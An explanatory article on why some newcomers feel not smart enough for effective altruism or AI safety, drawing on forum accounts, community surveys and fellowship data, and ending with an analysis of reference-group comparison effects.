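# Feeling not smart enough for effective altruism or AI safety

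## What do effective altruism and AI safety ask of newcomers?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to help others and act on them. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including research, engineering, policy and the organisations that support them. Both are recruiting, but some people who join or consider joining decide they are not clever enough to be useful, so they hold back, leave, or choose work that suits them badly. Whether they are right depends on what the work demands, whom they compare themselves with, and what they mean by "smart enough".

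EA began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, liken the founders' method to a maths problem: work out which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar. People in EA later applied the same reasoning to careers and problem areas, asking how big a problem is, how many people already work on it and whether more work would help. This led many of them to AI. They feared that advanced systems might act against human intentions, possibly causing human extinction, and saw few people trying to prevent it. Alignment research, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, addresses that fear most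 directly.

Effective altruism (EA) and AI safety overlap, but they are not the same. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), grants that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but he says it is false that EA is AI safety and points out that global health and development has for years received much more money. About 1,850 people answered the questions on priorities in the 2024 EA Survey. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about the same share did so for global health and poverty. The most involved respondents rated AI higher than the less involved did, so a newcomer who goes deeper into EA will probably hear more about AI.

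The AI safety field now recruits well outside EA. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), based on several weeks a contractor spent mapping the field's organisations, identifies groups such as Impact Academy, which exists solely to move established professionals from unrelated careers into AI safety.

### Where newcomers come in

Many people first encounter these ideas on the EA Forum or LessWrong. The EA Forum is effective altruism's main place for public discussion. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that 11,419 people logged in to the Forum in 2025, and that fewer than one in six of them both read at least 20 posts and wrote a post or comment. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, is for people who want to reason better, and a good deal of alignment research appears there first. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) gives curiosity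 about "making people more rational" as one reason for running the survey. On both sites, a newcomer meets other people mainly through their arguments.

80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. It publishes long reviews of particular careers and advises people individually.

Introductory courses usually involve several weeks of reading and discussion, online or in a university group. University groups often call their courses "fellowships", but anyone new to the subject can take one. Conferences come next. EA Global and EAGx conferences each bring together several hundred to over a thousand people for two or three days of talks and one-to-one meetings. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global, and community members run EAGx with its support, according to CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*.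 CEA held 24 EA Global conferences in the ten years from 2015 and selects who may attend them.

A research fellowship is a funded period of supervised research and, for many people, the way into a first job in AI safety. MATS (2026) describes its fellowship as 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or online, during which each fellow works on a project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. About 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. MATS planned its summer 2026 programme to be its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (*Summer 2026*). According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), 2,210 people applied, or roughly 18 for each place.

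### The kinds of work

People in EA distinguish direct work, a job spent on a problem itself, from giving money to those who work on it. Someone who is earning to give has taken a job partly for its pay in order to donate a large share. Between them the two communities need people for at least these kinds of work:

- research, which in AI safety means finding out how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, and elsewhere in EA might mean measuring whether a health programme saves lives;
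- engineering, which includes building the software and running the experiments that research depends on;
- policy, from drafting technical standards to advising governments;
- operations, meaning the budgets, hiring, contracts, offices and events without which an organisation stops;
- communications, including journalism, video and plain explanation;
- field-building, which is recruiting, training and connecting people so that a field grows;
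- donating, whether or not the donor chose a job for its pay.

Fellowships have begun to cover this range. MATS, for example, now takes applications in seven tracks, including policy and governance, systems security, and founding and field-building. Research was still the most common career plan in the 2024 EA Survey, where 18.5% of respondents gave it as their main strategy for having an impact. Another 15% chose earning to give, and 14% were still deciding.

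Research also carries the most prestige, partly for historical reasons. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical AI safety organisations, past and present, and only two of them, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predate 2010. MIRI began in 2000, when nobody had a powerful AI system to experiment on. Its researchers came to concentrate on idealised agents that they could study with pencil and paper, work known as agent foundations.

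One of MIRI's problems concerns a machine that takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, and that is designing a successor to follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the machine has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But both reason in the same logical system, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. By this route, the machine can fully trust only a successor that reasons in a weaker system, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. In 2016 MIRI researchers also published a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

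Work like this favours people with unusual mathematical talent, and a newcomer in those years could easily have thought such people were typical of the whole field. The field has changed since then. McAleese says MIRI's technical work ended in 2024 and lists the institute under advocacy from then on. Most technical staff in the count now do empirical work, running experiments on existing AI models.

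When 80,000 Hours estimated that there were about 300 technical AI safety researchers, it advised readers in a career review that technical safety research might be the highest-impact thing they could do with their careers, if it suited them. It also judged that research leads, who propose projects and set a team's direction, probably have more impact in general than the contributors who carry out the research.

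In *The career and the community*, Ngo (2019) recalls that newcomers to EA were first told that money was short, which made earning to give attractive, and later that talent was short and direct work mattered more. Jobs at EA organisations then gained status, partly because the people who gave out grants and advice held those jobs themselves, and earning to give "became uncool" without any leading figure having to criticise it. Ngo is writing about EA jobs in general, but gives "doing great AI safety research" as an example of a skill the movement lacked.

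### How many people, and with what education

EA has no formal membership, so nobody knows how many people belong to it. The closest thing to a count is the Centre for Effective Altruism's tally of people who use its programmes, sorted by how involved they are. Each row below, except the last, also includes the people who qualify for a higher level.

| Level of involvement | An example of what counts | 2024 | 2025 |
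| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring EA | opening three or more pages of the main EA website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively engaged | finishing an online course or attending an EAGx | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to take substantial action | attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Making significant contributions | holding a recognisably high-impact job | 2,250 | 2,700 |

The figure in the last row is CEA's least certain. It leaves out donors and people whose useful work is harder to recognise from a job title, and CEA extrapolated the numbers for the end of 2025 after a data supplier failed.

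AI safety is smaller. McAleese estimated in September 2025 that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 on technical work and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. This is probably too low. A researcher commented that the estimate counts staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses academics who do the same work under another name, and McAleese agreed. Such counts can also be too high. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* kept finding the same person on the staff lists of several organisations, and had to decide how much of an organisation to include when only a tenth or a quarter of its effort concerned AI.

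Both communities are highly educated. Of the people in the 2024 EA Survey who named a university they had attended, almost 30% named one in the world's top 25 and almost 80% one in the top 200. The survey is voluntary and less involved people probably answer less often, so these figures describe the core of the community better than its fringe. Applications to MATS give some idea of who is trying to enter AI safety. In the round before summer 2026, applicants with only a first degree were common, though outnumbered. Of the 1,296 applicants, 28% were at doctoral level, 36% at master's level and 35% at bachelor's level, while 2% had not been to college.

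### Three things "not smart enough" can mean

A person who says "I'm not smart enough" for effective altruism or AI safety may mean any of three things. They may think they aren't smart enough to do useful work in the field, regardless of who else is doing it. They may think they are less smart than the people around them. Or they may think they are unsuited to one particular role because it relies on abilities they lack, while another role would use the abilities they have.

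A hypothetical programmer, Ana, wants to run AI safety experiments. On an introductory course she learns faster than anyone else in her group, and programming is her strength, but she can't yet get a published experiment to work. She has chosen the right sort of job but is still below the level it requires. Two years later she joins a research group full of people with doctorates and mathematics medals. She is the slowest person in every discussion, but her experiments run and her colleagues build on the results, so she is good enough for the job despite being behind her peers. Later she moves to a team where she is as able as anyone, and her manager asks her to lead it. Leading means choosing which questions deserve a year's work, and Ana chooses badly. She is still a good engineer, but she is in the wrong role.

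According to 80,000 Hours, research leads need a firm grasp of theory and good judgement about what is worth studying, while contributors to experimental work need to be very good programmers. A person can easily have one set of skills without the other. Someone with the impostor phenomenon, a capable person's persistent belief that they are less able than others think, can be wrong on all three counts. Even a person who is worse than their colleagues at everything has a comparative advantage, which is a task they can do while giving up less other work than their colleagues would.

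Selection for the summer 2026 MATS programme came close to applying the three judgements in turn. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly missed a minimum bar. Automated scoring then ranked the rest, and the top 600 or so went through. In the experimental track, the scoring covered research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Finally, mentors ranked the applicants who had asked to work with them on their projects, and about 120 received offers. Applicants rejected at that last stage had already cleared the bar and outscored most of the field. They learned that certain mentors had preferred other people for certain projects that summer.

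## What do people who felt not smart enough say happened to them?

Some people decide they aren't smart enough for effective altruism or AI safety after a run of rejections, and others after reading a careers website. The accounts below come from the EA Forum and LessWrong, mostly from between 2020 and 2022. Two of the writers ended up in a different kind of work than they had first pictured, some kept going, and one left AI safety and wished they had left sooner.

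### Changing direction

In 2022 Olivia Addy, who had been involved in EA for nearly a year, wrote an EA Forum post about feeling that she didn't fit in. She had studied sociology, which she noted has a reputation as an easy degree, at a mid-ranking university, and then found what she called an average job. She doesn't mention being turned down for anything. Before EA she had never really thought of herself as not smart enough, and she still thought she was about average for the general population. But EA seemed to her to be looking for people with hard degrees from Oxford or Harvard who had learned to code at eight, and she couldn't follow some of what she read on the Forum. She thought EA was right to want such people, but she worried that others like her would arrive excited, find no place for themselves and lose interest.

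Olivia Addy was probably right that many people on the Forum had stronger academic records than hers. She had much less evidence for her belief that there was no useful work for her, and she soon began to take that belief back. In *All of Olivia Addy's Comments + Replies*, she says she had got down on herself unnecessarily, because plenty of people in EA didn't understand the harder posts either. She had got on well with everyone in EA she had talked to, but struggled with what she saw online. She already gave away part of her income and wanted her career to do good as well, but the jobs she saw people promote, such as alignment research or stopping the next pandemic, felt out of reach.

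In the same set of answers, she mentions that she is about to lead her first session of an introductory course that weekend, so her doubt had not stopped her from taking on work for the movement. Her Forum profile now lists her as grant lead for the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups campaigning against cages for hens, at the animal charity The Humane League. She doesn't connect that job to the replies she got in 2022. The job shows that an organisation in one of EA's main cause areas had a use for her, but not whether she could have done alignment research.

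Several people who replied to her post described their own experiences. One had been among the more analytical people in most of his friend groups, and joining EA shocked him too. He realized fairly quickly that he was more useful there for communications, management and understanding people. He now works with very analytical colleagues, tells them when he is confused, and relies on them to explain things and to remind him what else he contributes.

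Another replier had the opposite experience. They said they were below average in many skills that EA badly needs but fluent in mathematics, and that people in EA thought more highly of them than the replier considered rational. They had friends with higher IQs and a lot to offer whom they could not easily bring into the community. This reply deserves more weight than the merely kind ones because the writer had nothing to gain by saying it. If it is accurate, a newcomer who feels slow in EA conversations is partly noticing that the conversations reward one skill.

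A third commenter accidentally illustrated the problem by using the phrase "second moment of a distribution" for how much individuals differ from the average. Someone gently suggested that "variance" would be easier to follow. The commenter agreed and admitted that they had perhaps been unconsciously trying to show that they belonged, because they like to seem smarter than they are.

Reassurance could also backfire. The most upvoted answer tried to settle Addy's worry about credentials, but someone else then pointed out that its writer had produced an excellent report of more than a hundred pages on the neuroscience of consciousness. A reader reassured by the answer might well feel worse after looking up who wrote it.

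A handful of rejections can also mislead, even though they look like firmer evidence than a confusing forum post. Denise Melchin's *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020) describes how she first overestimated her prospects and then underestimated them. She came across EA in 2012, shortly before starting a mathematics degree in Germany, and volunteered a lot for EA while studying. People in the community praised her warmly, and the leader of one organisation said she could work there, which she took literally. Expecting an EA job, she stopped trying to do well in her degree. She also gave up political work that she now thinks may have been promising, because she thought people in EA didn't value it.

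In 2018 she applied for about seven research and grantmaking jobs, all at EA organisations, and reached the last stage four times. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes, offered her a three-month trial but could not provide a visa, and no other employer made her an offer. She had expected the trial offer to more or less end her search. Instead, she could not explain why she did so well in some settings and still didn't get a job, and she often wondered whether there was something seriously wrong with her.

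Melchin now thinks there was nothing to explain, because seven applications in a year is very few for such competitive jobs. If every final stage had four equally good candidates for one job, each candidate would have a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of losing four finals in a row, and Melchin missed one of hers because of a visa. Reaching the final stage in four of seven applications gives a person some reason to think well of herself.

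At the time, though, she says the state of her working life made her cry every week for more than two years. In 2019, already burnt out, she took a part-time job as a research assistant, mainly because it was an EA role. Late that year she began applying for ordinary graduate jobs, and in January 2020 she started as a data analyst in the UK Civil Service. Her misery was "basically cured overnight". By November she had been promoted, and was managing people and earning a good deal more.

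The new job also changed how she judged herself. She had never understood why people made so much of finding out what you are good at, since getting better at things seemed more important. At work she learned that finding your strengths mostly means finding out how good other people are at the same things. Colleagues praised her for traits she had considered weaknesses, and she turned out to be stronger in them than other analysts. She also hadn't realised how much people differed in some skills. And she came to think that employers mostly wanted to know whether she could solve their particular problem, not whether she was generally smart and capable, as she had assumed.

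Melchin had taken the EA organisations' decisions to mean that something was seriously wrong with her. Her promotion is evidence against that, though it can't show whether the organisations chose the wrong person. She warns that her analysis is probably at least a bit misguided, and she was writing in the first year of a job she loved.

### Carrying on

In November 2022 a LessWrong user called sudo, who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment, complained in *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* that people in the field keep hinting to newcomers that they may never be good enough. Some commenters described their own experiences in response.

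At a 2015 workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques, a senior member of the community told one commenter that they were probably not smart enough to work on alignment, because the commenter had avoided mathematics at high school and never done it competitively. By then the commenter had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months, or roughly 400 hours, and they found the verdict incredibly disheartening. They say they stuck around because other senior people encouraged them to keep trying. In 2017 the person who had made the judgement told the commenter that it was wrong.

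People rarely take back a judgement like that, and a retraction from the person who made it is harder to dismiss than a disappointed person's own disagreement. But it shows only that the senior person changed their mind about the commenter's ability, not what the commenter went on to achieve. Seven years after the workshop, the commenter wrote that they hadn't yet done much impressive alignment research, and added "so we'll see!"

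The date may matter too. In 2015, before the field turned mostly to experiments, MIRI's mathematical theory was still prominent in alignment, and someone thinking of that theory would naturally ask about contest mathematics. So the 2015 verdict could have been a reasonable guess about that kind of research but a bad one about the field as a whole. The commenter also admits to having both overestimated and underestimated other people's competence.

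A second commenter under sudo's post read the careers advice from 80,000 Hours in 2017 and thought, without anyone else's assessment, that they were obviously unqualified for alignment work. They are glad they ignored this first impression, and they recommend trying to think about alignment and seeing whether you are any good at it. They also mention a friend, respected in the community, whose opinion of them was unfavourable at first and later became strongly positive. The commenter says they are apparently the only person this friend has ever changed their mind about in that way.

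### Leaving

A commenter in the same discussion had given up on AI safety and wished they had done so earlier. Sudo had objected to describing each person as an "X% researcher" who should stay in alignment only if X is above some bar, Y. The commenter used those terms to say they had been below the bar. They suspected they would have been better off if the field's advice had plainly told people below the bar not to try, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. They now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning and were glad of it.

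The commenter did not want the field to become more encouraging, because they thought pushing too many people into AI safety would make more people suffer as they had. They also complained that advice on AI safety careers looks out for the whole EA project as well as for the reader, which makes it hard for readers to work out whether such a career would be good for them. By contrast, someone who wants to get into a university or an ordinary profession can find guidance written for their own benefit, on how to get in, earn good money, enjoy the work and avoid burning out.

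This person had tried the work, so they had more evidence of their ability than Addy did when she wrote her post or than the reader of 80,000 Hours did in 2017. But the comment doesn't describe what went wrong. Another user asked whether the obstacle had been practical, such as funding running out with no new grant or job to follow, or the worry about not being good enough. A researcher who ran out of money and failed to find more has learned something about how others rate their work, even if some of it was luck, whereas someone who stopped because they felt inadequate has only that feeling as evidence that they were below the bar.

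In another reply, someone thanked the commenter for trying and asked, without wanting to add pressure, whether they had considered helping to train newcomers or giving feedback on other people's proposals. The suggestion was generous, but the commenter had just explained how much happier they were outside the field.

### Without an answer yet

Believing that you lack talent can also spare you from deciding whether the arguments about AI risk are any good. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes joining a local EA group where people talked about the risks of AI. The writer liked EA but found this part of it weird, and the combination made them anxious. They coped by making excuses, trying to convince themselves that they couldn't understand AI risk, that they weren't talented enough ever to work on it, and that other things were more important anyway. Later they read *Superintelligence*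 and *Human Compatible*, two well-known books on the dangers of advanced AI, but as the title suggests, they still didn't reach a settled view.

One LessWrong writer had read the site since 2009 and had known from the age of twelve that advanced technology might go catastrophically wrong, but spent the next fifteen years on other things, including music, storytelling and a virtual-reality company that failed. The thought that most put them off AI safety, they said, was that they weren't smart enough to contribute anything meaningful. They half believed this, but also called it everyone's favourite "cope", a comforting story that people tell themselves. They thought it rested on an assumption that nobody is allowed to try without the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad contestant.

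They still thought it was the most likely explanation. They had a background in physics, mathematics and computer science, and said they had been particularly bad at all three. On a test they once took, their quantitative ability was 2.5 standard deviations below their verbal ability. That is a very large gap, but it doesn't show how high either ability was.

One person decided to try alignment research even though their opinion of their own ability had not improved. They had come to believe that dangerous AI might arrive so soon that they gave up a plan they had held since the fourth grade, to raise brilliant children who might do great things. If they walked away, they expected to lie awake trying to convince themselves that they hadn't condemned the people they loved. So they planned to publish their ideas about alignment, hoping someone would find the mistakes annoying enough to correct,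 to learn as quickly as possible whether they could do worthwhile independent research. They hoped to find a niche in work that depends more on words and concepts than on mathematics.

The writer saw that this test had a flaw. If their research went badly, it would be hard to tell how much was due to ability and how much to distance from other researchers. They lived in Southeast Asia and had a weak passport. Their most likely way of getting regularly to Berkeley, where much of the field works, was to spend two or three years on a master's degree to become a resident of somewhere like Canada. They thought that most research happens in offices and over lunch, and that someone working from a distance sees only the cleaned-up results. They guessed that failing to solve this problem within five years would cut their potential impact by at least half.

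An EA Forum member who had gone to less prestigious schools was in a similar position but had less of a plan. They had been turned down by the 80,000 Hours advising service and by the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that makes grants to individuals and projects. They didn't resent this, because they thought their potential and their project probably hadn't looked remarkable on paper. But everyone at an EA Global conference in 2022 had seemed clearly brilliant to them, as did many people on the Forum. The member felt inadequate in comparison and didn't know where they fitted in. They posted this as a short note because they didn't think it deserved a full post.

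The note mixes two kinds of evidence. The fund had judged one proposal against others competing for the same money, and the impression from the conference came from a day or two among people the organisers had selected. Neither is much evidence of whether the writer could do something useful. One person who replied had attended the kind of university the writer had in mind, and said that most of the students there were quite normal.

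### Who is missing

All these people chose to tell their stories in places where EA and AI safety people gather, and even the one who had left still commented there. This leaves out people who read a few posts, conclude that they aren't clever enough and stop reading without telling anyone. Addy was worried about this group but said she had no statistics on them.

This makes the stories a poor guide to how often such judgements are right. Suppose 100 people hear a verdict like the one from the 2015 workshop, 80 of the verdicts are correct, and everyone who hears a correct one quietly leaves to do something else. Of the other 20, suppose ten believe the verdict and leave too, while ten persist, do well and later talk about it. The public record would then contain ten stories, each about a senior person who was wrong, although the senior people were right four times out of five. The numbers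 are invented, but the commenter's story would look the same whether such verdicts were usually right or usually wrong.

The silence also hides the opposite kind of mistake. The ten capable people who believed the verdict never learn that it was wrong, and nobody comes back two years later to apologise. They might sincerely describe themselves as people who weren't smart enough.

Another limit is that several of these accounts date from 2022, and the AI safety workforce has more than doubled since then. Newer accounts tend to come from people who have already found a place in the field. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), for instance, describes entering the field through a fellowship in Cambridge and then attending a two-day alignment workshop in London. The writer met the bar for attending, which was higher than they had expected.

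## How common is the feeling, and does it drive people away?

Self-doubt seems to be common among people trying to build a career in AI safety, though the best evidence is one small survey. Nobody has measured how many people leave effective altruism or AI safety, or never start, because they think they aren't smart enough. Most surveys of the two communities had no question about this, and nearly all reached only people who were still involved.

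### How many people feel it

In 2024 an organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 local people who worked in AI safety or hoped to, for about an hour each, to find out what was holding them back. The organiser then drew up a questionnaire covering 15 barriers and two signs of poor mental health. The questionnaire reached 37 people, 17 of whom already worked in AI safety. Thirty-six people reported how often feelings such as low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure had troubled them on the way to a career in the field, and also answered a question about loneliness.

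| How often | Low confidence, self-doubt, fear of failure | Lonely or disconnected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 5 | 2 |
| Often | 13 | 12 |
| Sometimes | 12 | 12 |
| Rarely | 5 | 7 |
| Never | 1 | 3 |

Half of the 36 people felt this way often or always, and only one never did. The proportion was about the same in technical work (10 of 20) as in governance and policy (6 of 13). The 36 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, with so few people the true share could easily be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

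The question also covers more than doubts about intelligence. Someone may fear failure because there are hardly any jobs nearby, and respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest barrier, at 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5. A lack of mentorship came next (3.03), followed by confusion about how much more they would need to learn (2.72). The 15 barriers did not include a lack of ability. There was also no comparison group, and junior lawyers or doctoral students might have answered similarly. But everyone who answered was still pursuing AI safety, and nearly half had jobs in it, so plenty of people evidently carry on despite frequent self-doubt.

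For EA, the nearest thing to a measurement comes from the 2020 EA Survey, which asked people what, if anything, they personally disliked about EA. About a quarter of the sample (540 people) wrote an answer. Elitism was one of the most common complaints, along with a lack of diversity and a lack of interest in the causes EA focuses on most.

Someone who complains about elitism may feel stupid, or may feel clever enough and just dislike snobbery. The answers in a separate category, "high standards", were more revealing. A Forum reader who charted the results thought that both categories were about how people in EA treat others. One of the survey's analysts then reread the "high standards" comments and found that 75% of them didn't seem to be about that. Many respondents said they didn't think people in EA looked down on anyone. They felt bad because EA asks so much of its members, or because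 everyone else in it was so talented.

People can apparently feel less smart than those around them even when nobody is unkind. But the analyst didn't say how many "high standards" comments there were, or how many were about talent rather than the demands of EA, so we can't use them to estimate what percentage of the community feels this way.

Yi-Yang (2025) came closer to asking about the feeling itself in *What's your experience with elitism in EA?*, an EA Forum poll in which readers could agree or disagree with statements, including "I feel invisible and inadequate in EA". The description under that statement begins with a wish to be smarter, more competent and more accomplished, then mentions other people's grants, Forum scores and ultra-marathons, and the difficulty of following jargon in English. A single vote covers all of this, so a person who agrees might feel slow, or might just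 be tired of rejections.

Yi-Yang expected the poll to attract active Forum users and people with strong feelings about elitism, especially negative ones, and asked people to agree with whatever resonated, even if they thought it irrational. Two days in, a reader reported 35 agreements and 56 disagreements on what they called the first question, which suggests a turnout of about ninety. Even if a self-selected group this small voted lopsidedly on feeling inadequate, we would learn little about the rest of EA.

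People outside both communities have the feeling too. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises Vael Gates's interviews with close to 100 AI researchers, only 39% of whom had heard of AI alignment. Some said they would work on it or had already tried, while others felt unqualified. A career in AI research evidently doesn't always prevent the feeling. But those who felt unqualified may have meant only that they didn't know the subject, which would be reasonable if they had first heard of it from the interviewer.

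### Whether it drives people away

The 2019 EA Survey asked people to pick the main barriers to becoming more involved in EA, and 1,756 did. In the detailed results, 32% chose a lack of job opportunities that suited them, 30% chose having no close friends in EA, and 26% chose finding it too hard to get an EA job. The summary in the same write-up gives 29%, 28% and 23%, without explaining the difference. The summary percentages probably include people who skipped the question, since dividing the same answers by about 1,930 people instead of 1,756 gives the lower figures, and 1,934 people answered another question in the survey. If so, the higher figures are correct.

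None of the answer options that the analysts discuss mentions ability. "Too hard to get an EA job" is the closest, but a person could choose it because they felt they weren't smart enough for the job, because many others had applied, or because they needed a visa. About half of the people who chose it weren't planning to work at an EA non-profit. Highly engaged people chose it more often than less engaged people, which suggests that the complaint comes largely from people involved enough to try for one of these jobs. Women were more likely than men to say that EA was elitist or unwelcoming.

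Respondents could also write in their own barrier, and 412 did. This is better evidence, because they were free to say they weren't clever enough. Among them, 29% said they were too busy and 24% mentioned other personal circumstances. A further 10% felt they were already involved enough, and smaller numbers disagreed with EA, lived in the wrong place or found EA too demanding. The analysts describe no theme of lacking ability, though they left 123 answers uncategorised.

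If feeling not smart enough were one of the main things holding back people already in EA, more survey respondents should have mentioned it. This is fairly weak evidence that it isn't, because "I'm too busy" is easier to write, and someone who was sure they had nothing to offer would be unlikely to fill in a long survey about EA.

The same survey tried to find out about people who had left by asking those who remained. Of 1,553 respondents, 27% knew somebody who had once been engaged in EA and no longer was. Among people who knew more than ten others in EA well enough to ask a favour, it was 72%. The analysts used 421 answers about why a particular person had left:

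- 31% said the person lacked interest in the ideas or motivation
- 30% said they had had bad experiences with other people in EA
- 28% said they had lacked concrete opportunities to put EA into practice
- 25% said they had lacked a community or friends interested in EA
- 21% said their life circumstances had changed.

Respondents could choose several reasons. Someone who left because they felt stupid could be counted under any of the first four, depending on what their friends noticed. Olivia Addy worried that newcomers like her would find no place for themselves and lose interest, and a friend watching that happen would probably tick "lack of interest". Respondents were more likely to say they didn't know the reason when the person who left had been very engaged.

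People who run local groups see more of the people who leave. *Retention in EA* draws on conversations with about 20 people recommended for their knowledge of why members stay or go, most of them organisers of groups outside universities. It lists "inability to contribute" first among the major reasons for leaving, ahead of poor cultural fit or conflict, major life events, and burnout. This is the closest answer in these surveys to "I'm not good enough to be useful", but it also covers an excellent researcher who can't find a funded job, or a nurse with two small children and no free evenings. The organisers were describing what they had seen, and they couldn't easily observe how intelligent people privately thought they were.

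Later surveys focused more on satisfaction than on reasons for leaving. Rethink Priorities' *updates on community health survey results* covers 398 people surveyed between December 2023 and January 2024, a year after FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors. About 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22% rated the choice of causes a very important reason, 20% the leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, and 18% scandals.

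Elitism had its own category, but it wasn't among the five most common. Rethink Priorities defined it as things like EA's focus on certain schools and educational backgrounds, so it wouldn't cover people who thought EA was right to be selective and that they fell short, which is roughly what Addy thought.

In the 2024 EA Survey, average satisfaction with the community was 7.11 out of 10, slightly down from 7.26 in 2020. About 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and 5% thought it unlikely. When asked how contact with EA had affected their mental health, 37% said it had improved, 14% said it had worsened, 39% said it had stayed about the same, and the rest didn't know. Highly engaged people were more likely to report a change in either direction, and 18% of them said their mental health had worsened, compared with 9% of the less engaged.

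These figures make it hard to argue that EA leaves most of its members feeling worthless. They are much less informative about the 14%, who might have been worn down by comparing themselves with brilliant colleagues or by thinking about human extinction. Respondents estimated how likely they were to stay, but the published results don't include reasons they might leave.

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people get into the field, ran a survey asking "Why not work on AI safety?" It shared the survey as widely as it could. One of the people behind it guessed that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so many of them were probably interested in the subject but hadn't committed to anything.

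However, the written findings in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* leave out the answers to that question and focus on what respondents said would help them. Academics wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. The same analysis covers 61 people surveyed about AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Most of them planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, so the course hadn't put them off.

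### What it would take to measure

This evidence is not enough to estimate a rate, even roughly. The surveys show that some people who stay doubt themselves, and that organisers cite "unable to contribute" as a reason other people leave. Connecting the two would require knowing how many people had doubts at the start.

The share of people with doubts among those who stayed doesn't show whether doubters were more likely to leave, however many people are surveyed. Suppose 1,000 people begin an introductory course, and 400 of them doubt their ability. Within two years, half of the doubters and 30% of the others leave. That leaves 200 doubters and 420 others, so 32% of those who stayed have doubts. Now suppose that only 320 people had doubts at the start, and that 30% of both groups left. Then 224 doubters and 476 others remain, and the share with doubts is again 32%, even though the first case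 includes 80 departures that wouldn't have happened if doubters had left at the same rate as the others.

A better survey would start before anyone had left, with everyone who began an introductory course over, say, six months. Researchers would ask them separately whether they thought they could do useful work in the field, how they compared with others in it, and whether they suited the role they had in mind. Participants would also rate other worries, such as money, location and doubts about the arguments. The researchers would contact all of them again after one year and after two, and pay them for replying. Anyone who had left would first explain why in their own words, and then see a list of reasons that included "I didn't think I was clever enough".

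The study would need to start with about 1,300 newcomers, assuming that doubters and non-doubters were equally numerous and that 60% of each group replied to the later questions. That would give about 385 replies per group. If 50% of doubters and 40% of the others left, this would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There are probably enough newcomers, judging by the Centre for Effective Altruism's count of actively engaged people. Records of event attendance and programme applications would give some idea of what had happened to those who didn't reply.

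Even if people who doubt their ability leave more often, the doubt may not be the cause. If weaker candidates both doubt themselves more and get more rejections, they will leave more often whatever they believe. Fellowships could help separate the effects of doubt and ability. MATS already scores its applicants, and it could ask them to rate their own ability before they hear the result. If the less confident of the rejected applicants with similar scores were less likely to apply again anywhere, that would suggest that their opinion of themselves was holding them back, beyond whatever the scores measure.

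People who read one careers page and close it would still be missing, since they never sign up for a course or apply for a fellowship. To find them, researchers would have to look outside the community, as Gates did. They could survey final-year students in subjects such as computer science and public policy, and ask those who had once considered working on AI safety why they hadn't pursued it.

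## Why do these communities make capable people feel inadequate?

Someone can go from feeling clever to feeling slow without any change in their ability. Effective altruism and AI safety communities could cause this in at least four ways. They bring unusually able people together, they may treat raw talent as the key to success, their members seem to misjudge what other members value, and newcomers soon hear jargon and talk about who is smart. The best evidence on the first two comes from schools and universities, so applying it to EA involves some guesswork.

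### Being surrounded by able people

People judge their ability partly by comparing themselves with a reference group, usually the people around them. Suppose Ben is at the 90th percentile of the population in the ability his work needs, and he joins a community whose members all come from the top 16%. Out of every 16 people at that level, ten are better than Ben and six are worse, so most people he meets there are better than he is, and he is at about the 38th percentile of his new reference group (6 ÷ 16 = 37.5%).

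The same calculation works for other people and other groups:

| Percentile in the population | Among the top half | Among the top 16% | Among the top 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90th | 80th | 38th | below everyone |
| 95th | 90th | 69th | below everyone |
| 98th | 96th | 88th | 50th |

Ben's fall in rank makes the difference in ability look bigger than it is. If ability follows a normal curve, the top 16% are roughly the people more than one standard deviation above the population average. They average about 1.53 standard deviations above it, and Ben is at 1.28. On a test scaled like an IQ test, he would score less than four points below the average member. People in a selected group are close together in ability, so a small difference can lower someone's rank by many places.

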